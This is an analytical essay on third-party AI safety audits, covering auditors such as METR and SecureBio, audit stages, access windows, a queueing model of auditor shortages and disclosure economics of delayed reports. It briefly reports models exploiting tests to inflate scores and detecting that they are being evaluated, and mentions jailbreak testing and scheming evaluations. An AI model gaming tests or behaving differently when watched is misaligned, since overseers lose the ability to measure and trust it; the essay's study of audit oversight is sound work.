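# Telling a shortage of AI auditors from deliberate delay in third-party AI audits

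## What is a third-party AI audit, and where can it be held up?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) examines an AI system or the company that builds it (the developer). The auditor may be a nonprofit, a business or a government body. It may test a model, try to get past the model's safeguards, or review how the developer handles safety. Before a model goes public, outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them.

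Third-party AI audits sometimes come late, stop early or never reach the public. A shortage of auditors, slow paperwork or a party that would rather keep the result unknown can cause any of these outcomes. The causes look much alike from outside, so telling them apart starts with understanding how an audit runs and who can hold it up at each stage.

### Who audits, and why self-testing is not enough

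Nonprofits do much of the auditing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much AI systems can do on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own aims, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Companies also take part. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded assessors, auditors who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

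Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including Kenya and the European Union. The institutes also write guidance for other auditors, and UK AISI describes the network's first such document as support for a growing body of third-party evaluators. Several auditors can assess the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, UK AISI and CAISI had added outside checks on its models. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development) as well as the final launch candidates.

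Developers also run their own tests, usually with better access than any outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on those tests alone. First, a developer may fail to foresee how its system could do harm. Second, it is competing on speed and market position while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The paper also reports that pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems. Both accounts come from supporters of outside testing, but a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

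Terms in this field are not settled. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), an evaluation is a specific test, and an assessment is a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous checks on a developer's claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information, and they write that nothing meeting their definition yet existed at the end of 2025. Most examinations reported in the news would not meet that definition. A wider sense of "audit" is more useful for questions of timing, because a week's delay raises the same doubts whether it affects a model test or a review of company records.

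### The steps of an audit

METR's examination of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 is documented well enough to follow, and other audits provide detail where the record is limited.

An audit begins with an agreed scope and a contract. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the question as whether GPT-5, or models not far beyond it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its makers intended) or its usefulness to criminals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contract. Auditors sign a non-disclosure agreement, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and need written approval before they publish. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so outsiders who cannot see the agreed dates cannot tell whether anyone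 missed them.

Either the developer or the auditor can stall a contract, but the developer has more power to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Both accounts imply that the developer decides when an audit takes place.

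The next stage is access, which only the developer can grant. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The access window runs from the auditor's first usable access to the date its findings are due. Access to the wrong version of a model does not count as usable. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version the public will get, and for versions without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if somebody defeated the filters. OpenAI says that such sensitive access requires strict security measures, which is reasonable because an unfiltered model is dangerous if misused.

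The pace of testing depends partly on the auditor, and careful testing is slow for good reasons. OpenAI reports that METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the test rather than doing the task, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Without that review, the audit would have finished sooner, but its estimate would have been about twice as high.

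The auditor also has to wait for the developer during testing. In its work on GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The model may also change midway, and the auditor then has to decide which tests to rerun on each new checkpoint. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the team had access to several checkpoints over the assessment period, and for simplicity it presents results on one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate".

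Then the auditor drafts its findings and shows them to the developer. A developer can therefore know the findings before the public does. According to Lucas Sato of METR, OpenAI had an interim report on GPT-5 by 1 August 2025, the month the model came out. The auditor controls the drafting. SecureBio, for example, keeps control of the analysis and the wording, and lets developers point out confidential business information. But an auditor can have its own reasons to go slowly. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

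Publication review is the developer's right to read, redact or approve the report before it appears. When METR examined a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the post. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report from the GPT-5 report, and Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. His statement is some evidence, but a reader would need the redacted passages to check it. SecureBio's written rule is that developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results, and that SecureBio states whether any redactions it makes materially affect its conclusions.

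The auditor may publish its own report, as METR and SecureBio have done, or the developer may summarise the findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. If the findings appear only in the system card, the developer decides when they are published.

If the audit found a fault, the last step is to test the fix. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the cycle to NPR as testing, then fixes, then more testing before the developer decides on release. An outside re-test needs fresh access, so the developer again controls the pace. The developer can also do the re-test itself. OpenAI says that it re-ran jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) from earlier testing to make sure that GPT-6 Astra resisted them. This is good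 practice, but the company is again checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them.

For each step, the table lists an innocent cause of delay and a self-serving one. The self-serving causes are possibilities based on who must act next, not findings about any particular company.

| Step | Who controls the pace | Innocent cause | Self-serving cause |
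|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and contract | Both sides, the developer more | Lawyers need time to settle secrecy terms for a new kind of test | The developer haggles until only a quick test fits before launch |
| Access | Developer | Engineers are still securing a version without filters | The developer holds back a version that is ready |
| Testing | Auditor, with the developer's help | Odd results need checking by hand | The developer answers questions slowly, so the hardest tests go unfinished |
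| Draft findings | Auditor | The only specialist who can interpret the results is busy with another model | The auditor puts off an awkward conclusion to protect its future access |
| Publication review | Developer | Reviewers find a passage that would help an attacker | The developer sits on the draft until launch publicity has died down |
| Publication | Auditor or developer | The auditor is correcting an error it found late | A government institute holds its report to spare a favoured national company |
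| Re-test after a fix | Developer | The fix is harder than expected | The developer declares the fix sufficient and offers no new access |

### Why a shortened window counts as delay

Ending an audit early can do the same damage as starting it late. For example, an audit might need ten working days, with findings due on launch day. The auditor will finish only half the tests if access opens five days late, or if access opens on time but the developer brings the launch forward by five days. Either way, nobody knows at launch what the other half would have shown. A late start is easy to see, but the audit with the earlier launch may look punctual because its report comes out on launch day.

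The equivalence holds only if the due date stays fixed when the start is late. Under a release gate, a rule that keeps the model from release or use until the auditor has finished, a late start delays the developer but leaves no gap in knowledge. Some lost days also matter more than others. An auditor that knows access will come late can prepare its tests in the meantime, while one that loses access without warning loses the final checks, the kind that halved the estimate for GPT-5.4.

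SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It reported that it did not systematically assess how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaking, and was therefore uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around them. SecureBio did not attribute this gap to the short access period, and jailbreaking was not a focus of its work, so more time might not have helped. For GPT-6 Astra, NPR reports that SecureBio reduced its scope and received four business days instead of the agreed five.

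### Kinds of delay

A capacity limit is a shortage of staff, computing power or tools that would delay the audit regardless of what it would find. Auditors can be short of capacity, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Developers can be too, for example when a security team has other requests to handle first. Neglect, by contrast, means that the resources were available but nobody used them, as when an access request goes unread for two weeks because the person who handled such requests has left the company.

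Deliberate delay is avoidable delay that a party chooses because it benefits from the audit being late. The benefit may be unrelated to safety. For example, a developer may want its engineers to work on the launch instead of answering an outsider's questions, or may worry that news of an unreleased product will leak. Concealing delay is a narrower and more serious kind, in which the party knows of or suspects a safety problem that the audit would reveal. Suspicion counts because a developer that suspects a problem can avoid learning more by keeping the testers away.

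It helps to ask how long the wait would have been if everyone had expected a clean result. If limited capacity or neglect caused the delay, the wait would have been just as long. If someone was delaying the audit to hide an expected bad result, it would probably have been shorter. But a developer that puts off every audit to protect its launch dates will put off the clean ones too, so an unchanged wait does not rule out deliberate delay.

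Underfunding by choice is hard to place among these. A developer might have only one employee to prepare access for all its auditors. The employee warns that the queue has reached six weeks and asks for a colleague, but management refuses, though it has the money. The next auditor to apply faces a real six-week wait that the employee can do nothing about. The same situation arises when a government requires audits but understaffs its own institute, or when an auditor accepts more contracts than it can carry out.

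The shortage was real at the time, but calling it a capacity limit is misleading over the whole year because somebody chose it. Whether it was also deliberate delay depends on why they chose it. Management was neglectful if it spent the money elsewhere without considering audits. If it refused the funding because slow audits suited it, it deliberately delayed them through the budget rather than the access queue.

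### Five questions to ask of a late audit

These distinctions come down to five questions, best taken in order.

1. Was the audit late?
2. Whose action was everyone waiting for?
3. Was the delay avoidable?
4. Did that party intend it?
5. Did it hide a known problem?

Suppose a contract promises a report by launch day and the report appears three weeks later. The audit was held up by the contract's standard, and a shortened window would also count as a holdup. But you can't tell from the date alone who caused the delay. The auditor may still have been writing the report, or the developer's lawyers may have been reading it.

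If the lawyers caused the delay, they may have needed all three weeks, for example because the draft described a weakness that attackers could use and the engineers had to fix it first. If they needed only two days, most of the delay was avoidable, but it could still have been an accident, such as sending the draft to someone on holiday. Even if the lawyers held the draft on purpose, they might have been protecting a trade secret from a competitor, with no safety problem anywhere in the report.

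The fifth question is also easy to get wrong, because a known problem and a late audit can occur together by chance. A developer may know about a flaw in its model, and may even have told the auditor about it, while the report is late because two of the auditor's staff fell ill. An internal memo about the flaw would prove that the developer knew about it, but not that the developer contributed to the delay.

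## How scarce are AI auditors, and how long a wait does scarcity alone explain?

A delay was avoidable only if someone could have done the work sooner. So when a developer or an auditor blames a staff shortage, outsiders need to know how many people can do such work, how often they receive requests, and how long each audit keeps them busy. Public information partly answers these questions, and simple mathematics can turn those answers into a rough estimate of the wait to expect.

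### Staff and money

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff that October. The three outlets may have counted contractors differently, but METR's staff has grown to at most two and a half times its March 2024 size.

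Its funding has grown faster. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in 2024, according to its tax filing. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has far more money than it had before.

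Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said in the summer of 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, relays more of the same interview. METR then had 35 people and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Paying all 35 the top salary would have cost about $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would have covered four years of salaries, leaving aside computing and other costs. This supports Barnes's view that talent is now a tighter limit than money.

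A shortage of talent is hard to separate from a shortage of money. In an appeal for donations, Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's central constraint was growing its team, and that fundraising limited recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies were raising their pay so quickly. METR wants to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer, so its budget covers fewer hires as developers' salaries rise. Headcount can also overstate new capacity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers from top PhD programmes, but also moving some of its strongest contractors, who were already doing work for METR, into full-time jobs.

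Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". He was talking about the whole field, and he may be right about most of it. METR can attract large donations because it is well known. A new auditor without donors needs another source of money, and the obvious one is the companies it would examine.

An auditor with a business model can grow quickly. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But a growing field may still lack the specialists a particular audit needs, because an expert in testing models on industry tasks can't take over a biosecurity assessment when SecureBio is busy.

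CNBC gives no staff or budget figures for Apollo Research, UK AISI or the American institute, CAISI. There is some evidence that the US government wanted outside help. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 CAISI's predecessor authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. Scale AI argued in its announcement that governments would be unlikely to meet demand even if they built their own testing infrastructure, but the company was selling the alternative.

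Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion about the size of the task in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. They call this a rough first approximation and concede that the size of an industry need not track its demand for audits. Still, hundreds of people for one jurisdiction is far more than METR's few dozen, who work with several of the largest developers at once.

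### How long auditors get with a model

If staff were the only limit, auditors would get as much time with a model as they could use. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects public statements about how long outside testers had before launch. Chen used an AI model to help compile the list and spot-checked it, and he warns that it covers only audits whose length somebody disclosed. The table draws on his list, on METR's own account of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and on NPR for GPT-6 Astra.

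| Model | Launch | Auditor | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 22 days to preliminary results, 28 days to launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | At most 7 days |
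| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 10 days to a preliminary report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

The access windows in the list did not shrink steadily. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, and the longest window was for GPT-5, a year later. But UK AISI went from eight days with one Claude Opus model to three working days with the next, and SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models also fell. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several auditors have adopted, advises that a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days. GPT-5's window reaches that figure only if it is counted up to launch day, a week after METR delivered its preliminary results.

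Some windows were shorter in practice than the table suggests. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the newer checkpoint was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Apart from passages about the early checkpoint, the published results date from after the bug notice, so METR had about two days to collect the data for its preliminary report. A bigger team could have rerun the tests faster but would still have had to wait until 12 November for the notice.

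In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap kept them from running large tests before launch. Suppose four auditors share such a connection equally for eight days, and each could use its full capacity. Each gets the equivalent of two days of sole access, although all four could truthfully report an eight-day window.

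Axios also describes costs that no access agreement would remove. Larger tests use more computing power. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp said that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. These capacity limits would slow an audit of a harmless model as much as an audit of a dangerous one.

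A cap on usage is harder to classify, because the developer may have little computing power to spare in the weeks before a launch or may have given testers a low priority. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to follow from developers granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". His explanation fits the windows and the caps better than it fits the price of vulnerabilities.

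A shortage of auditors should also make finished models wait until a team is free. In the cases with known dates, the auditor was ready, but the model came late or the launch came early, which left a short window for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even a well-staffed auditor would struggle to design a new test in that time.

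Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a shortage of staff and a late start can combine. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. It might have built them sooner with more staff or an earlier start.

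### Which was scarcer, auditors or access?

The head of METR addressed this question in 2024, after an Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that nobody could yet carry out a strong third-party audit, so one seemed "a fabricated option". The employee pointed out that Anthropic had committed to seeking outside feedback and was funding new evaluators. Another participant replied that Anthropic could give METR earlier and better access and let it publish more.

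Barnes agreed that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained". It could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, and she understood why developers found this annoying. She did not want to discourage competitors by appearing to have the field covered, and she did not want the public to believe that METR officially oversaw all the companies and would raise the alarm if something were wrong.

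But she thought that developers' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". She said this was especially true of work that takes little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. This is her strongest argument, because a staff shortage might explain why METR had not run a month of tests but is a poor explanation for why it had not gone through a checklist.

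Barnes also expected that if METR had a formal relationship with a developer and skipped an evaluation for lack of capacity, both would usually want to say so publicly. They would say that the developer was doing its part, and that any missing evaluations were METR's fault and "shouldn't be counted against the lab".

Such a statement would take little effort and would show which side the audit was waiting on. It would be less reliable when the two sides disagreed, because an auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill might accept undeserved blame, especially if the developer had the right to approve the text. A joint statement with dates would be more convincing, since readers could see when the auditor asked for access and when it had a team free.

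Barnes had an interest in arguing for more access, but she was also admitting a weakness in her own organisation, and later events partly support her. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI had already answered METR's checklist for GPT-5. Much of the inexpensive work that Barnes listed in 2024 has therefore happened at one company or another, and she then named talent as the main limit. For METR's deeper investigations, the main limit seems to have shifted from access towards staff. The short windows before launches suggest a much smaller shift for pre-release tests.

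METR has also changed how it spends its time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and only two for the first nine months of 2026. METR considers a periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risk of misalignment than a test of one model at launch. These assessments are slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that colleagues had spent "the last few months" on a single investigation at Anthropic. So a new model may lack a METR report because METR decided that its people were more useful elsewhere.

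### A model of an honest queue

A developer needs more than staff numbers to estimate how long it will wait for an audit. A century ago, the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out a formula for how long callers at a telephone exchange wait for a free line. It works equally well for clients waiting for a free team of auditors.

A hypothetical auditor has three teams, and each audit occupies one team for four weeks on average. Requests arrive at random, and audit lengths vary at random, with many short audits and a few very long ones. Clients who find all three teams busy wait in a single queue. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/3 queue, where 3 is the number of teams and each M stands for "memoryless". The time since the last request doesn't help predict when the next will come, and the time already spent on an audit doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

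Let *a* be the number of requests per week multiplied by the average length of an audit in weeks. It equals the average number of teams at work, and it has to stay below three or the queue will grow for ever. Erlang's C formula gives the probability *C* that a new client has to wait:

B = (a³ ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ (3 − a)

C = B ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2 + B)

Average wait in weeks = C × 4 ÷ (3 − a)

*B* is only an intermediate step. With one request every two weeks (0.5 a week), *a* is 2 and *B* is 4. *C* is then 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, and the average wait, counting clients who do not wait, is 1.8 weeks.

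With 0.7 requests a week, *a* is 2.8, *B* is 54.9, *C* is 88% and the average wait is 17.5 weeks. A 40% rise in requests has made the wait almost ten times as long. The three teams can finish 0.75 audits a week, so their margin for catching up after a busy spell has shrunk from 0.25 audits a week to 0.05.

Clients of the same honest auditor will wait very different lengths of time. At the lower rate, more than half start at once, but about 6% wait longer than eight weeks. At the higher rate, 12% still start at once, while nearly a quarter wait more than six months. A single wait, long or short, is therefore weak evidence of anything.

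Real auditing differs from the model in ways that can affect the wait more than the number of requests does. The table shows the average wait when the model is changed in one way at a time.

| Assumption | Average wait at 0.5 requests a week | Average wait at 0.7 requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.8 weeks | 17.5 weeks |
| Requests arrive in pairs | 3.3 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Each team can handle only its own third of the requests | 8 weeks | 56 weeks |
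| Audits take five weeks on average | 7 weeks | Grows without limit |
| The auditor adds a fourth team | 0.3 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The pairs matter because releases cluster. METR published six model reports between 31 January and 16 April 2025, then only one in the next 16 weeks. Publication dates only roughly indicate when requests arrived, and METR could choose when to do two of the six reports because they involved no developer. But competing developers often release models at about the same time, so their audit requests are likely to cluster too. An auditor with enough staff for a year's requests can still have too few when several arrive at once.

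Specialisation has an even larger effect. In the basic model any team can take any request, so nobody waits while a team is idle. If each team covers only one area, such as biology, cybersecurity or loss of control, a biology request may wait for months while the cybersecurity team is idle. Most real auditors specialise, so the total number of auditors is a poor guide to the wait for any one of them.

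The row with longer audits may describe the near future. Both METR and Axios report that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect that they are being tested, so auditors have more results to check by hand. If this adds one week to a four-week audit, the average wait roughly quadruples at the lower rate, and the three teams can no longer keep up at the higher rate.

Some of the model's other simplifications make the waits too long. If every audit took exactly four weeks, the waits would be about half as long. The 17.5-week wait is also a long-run average that a queue starting empty would take years to reach, so an auditor that has been busy for only a few months can't reasonably cite the full figure.

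The model's least realistic assumption is that clients wait. A developer without a release gate can launch on schedule and drop its audit request. Erlang had a second formula for callers who hang up when every line is busy. Under that formula, with no waiting, three teams would lose 21% of audits at the lower rate and 32% at the higher. A severe shortage of auditors may therefore result in models that nobody outside the company tested, without any late reports.

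Scarcity alone can explain a wait of anywhere from a few days to most of a year, depending on how close the auditor is to full capacity. An auditor that blames a wait on scarcity should be able to say how many requests it receives, how many teams it has and how long its audits take. With those figures, anyone can check whether the wait is plausible.

### What an honest backlog looks like

In the model, a client's place in the queue depends only on when it asked for an audit, not on who it is or what the audit finds. Real backlogs are messier, but a wait caused by a shortage should still resemble the model's in several ways.

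A shortage of staff should delay all of an auditor's clients. If an auditor starts one developer's audits immediately and keeps the others waiting for two months, the number of staff can't be the whole explanation. That developer may have an innocent advantage, such as a standing contract or models that need only the specialists who are free. Waits can also differ by chance when there are few clients, so showing favouritism requires a statistical comparison of many delays.

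An auditor should be able to state the order in which it takes requests. "First come, first served" is the simplest rule, but an auditor could reasonably put the most dangerous models first. If it announces that rule in advance, a developer with a low-risk model can see why it is waiting. Scarcity alone does not explain why a request would drop down the list, without any such rule, just after the developer complained about an earlier report.

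More staff should shorten the wait, but not immediately. At 0.7 requests a week, the queue in the basic model averages about 12 clients. A fourth team raises the auditor's capacity to one audit a week, so the queue shrinks by 0.3 requests a week, and clearing all 12 takes about 40 weeks. New employees also need training before they can add capacity. If the new team has been in place for two years, requests have not increased and clients still wait as long as before, a shortage is no longer a good explanation, especially if a suitable team is idle.

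Finally, a delay caused by a shortage of auditors should fall between the request and the first day of testing, before the auditor has any findings to hide or fear. If the audit ran on time and the report stalled only after the developer had read the draft, a shortage of testers did not cause the delay. Lawyers and security reviewers can have backlogs too, but those should also hold up favourable drafts.

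This last pattern is better evidence about the auditor than about the developer. A developer has usually run its own tests before it requests an audit, and if they went badly, it can make the request late, knowing that the auditor has a queue. The wait that follows is real, and the auditor's records of it would look the same whatever the developer's motive. An investigator could detect the late request only by comparing its date with the date the model was ready to test.

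The same reasoning applies to shortages at a developer, such as having only one employee to prepare access for every auditor. If this shortage explains the delay, all the auditors should wait, in an order the employee can explain, and the wait should shrink when a colleague joins.

### Why serious findings take longer

Once testing has begun, the result does affect the timetable, and for good reason. An auditor that finds something alarming has to make sure it is not mistaken before writing its report.

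The manual checks that halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 were this kind of work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor searched 385 test runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff then read those 27 and decided that 14 were genuine cases. This review would have been unnecessary if the model had never appeared to cheat.

When METR (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR estimated how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It needed other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was probably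 not far beyond its competitors.

Later steps lengthen in the same way. The developer will want to reproduce a serious result and may dispute it. Publication review takes longer because the report contains more information that could help an attacker. If the developer changes the safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, they need to be re-tested.

Reports with bad news will therefore tend to come out later than reports with good news, even if everyone is honest and hard-working. The delay can also spread to other companies. While a team spends four extra weeks on a serious finding, it can't start its next audit, so a developer with a safe model may have to wait because of a fault in a competitor's model.

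## When does a developer gain from a late audit?

A late audit can cost a developer money or spare it bad publicity. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the developer is allowed to sell the model before the audit is finished.

### The effect of a release gate

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a week from a new model while its audit is pending, $11 million a week after a good report and $6 million a week after a bad one. A successor will replace the model on a fixed date, so the developer can't make up lost weeks later. The table shows how one more week of delay would change the developer's income.

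| | If the report will be good | If the report will be bad |
|---|---|---|
| No release gate | Loses $1 million | Gains $4 million |
| Release gate | Loses $11 million | Loses $6 million |

If a gate prevents the developer from selling a model until the audit is finished, each extra week of delay costs it a week's income from that model, whatever the auditor finds. Without a gate, the model is on sale throughout the audit, so delay only postpones any effect the report would have.

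A developer can prefer delay without knowing the audit's result. Without a gate, delay brings in more money on average if the chance of a bad report is above 20%. Customers also seem to assume a 20% chance, because $10 million is the average of the two incomes at that chance. So a developer gains from delay when it thinks a bad report is more likely than its customers do.

A gate shifts the power to delay from the developer to the auditor. An auditor that can cost a developer $11 million by taking another week has the leverage to ask for a higher fee. A government institute could hold up a foreign company's model to help a domestic one. Even an honest official may be slow, because the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but would hardly notice if a harmless one came out a month late.

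A developer facing a gate will want a short audit, so it may press for fewer tests or an easier scope. But it also has a reason to want more auditors, because at $11 million a week, the 17.5-week average wait for the busy auditor in the queue model would cost it more than $190 million, far more than another audit team would.

Requiring approval before a product can be sold does not ensure that the public learns the test results. Drug companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, which protects patients. But Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What But also When*, point out that a company need not promptly publish clinical trial results it receives before approval, even though investors may care about them a great deal.

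### Why silence should look bad

The income figures assume that customers think no worse of a model as its audit drags on, but economists have given reasons why customers should. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that the seller can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying that there were at least three. Sellers who expect buyers to reason this way reveal the true number.

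The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose that safety scores run from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), that every score is equally likely, and that everyone knows every developer has its result. If the public rated silent developers at the average of 0.5, all those with higher scores would publish. The remaining developers would average 0.25, so those scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too, and the average of the rest would fall to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

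Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman and a buyer who responds to missing information with "extreme skepticism". The result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The public often can't tell whether an auditor has finished, and a developer with a bad report can say nothing about it.

Publishing may also harm a developer in itself, for example by giving away a trade secret. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a standard model of this. Suppose that the harm is equivalent to losing 0.1 on the safety scale, and that developers scoring below *T* stay silent. The silent developers' average score is *T* ÷ 2, and a developer scoring exactly *T* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. So *T* − 0.1 = *T* ÷ 2, which gives *T* = 0.2. The fifth of developers with the worst scores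 stay silent, even though everyone knows that they have results.

Publishing an AI audit is likely to do more harm when the results are bad, because a report describing serious weaknesses would help attackers more than a clean one would. The developers with the best excuse for not publishing will therefore often be those with the worst results.

### When nobody knows whether the audit is finished

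Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One explanation is that a manager may have no information and can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

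In the audit example, let *q* be the probability that a developer has a finished audit. The other developers are still waiting for theirs, and they can't prove it. The public rates each silent developer at the average safety of all silent developers, and a developer with a result publishes only if its score is higher than that rating. The lowest score worth publishing, *t*, therefore equals the rating.

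Two groups are silent. A share 1 − *q* of all developers are still waiting, and their average safety is ½. A share *qt* have results below *t*, and their average is *t* ÷ 2. The average for both groups together has to equal *t*:

t = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t ÷ 2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

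Its positive solution is:

t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] ÷ q = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

Substituting this value of *t* into (1 − *q*) + *qt* gives √(1 − *q*), the share of all developers who stay silent. Among these silent developers, the share who are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − *q*). The table applies these formulas to 1,000 developers.

| q | Lowest score worth publishing | Still waiting | Hiding a result | Share of silent developers who are hiding |
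|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 68% |
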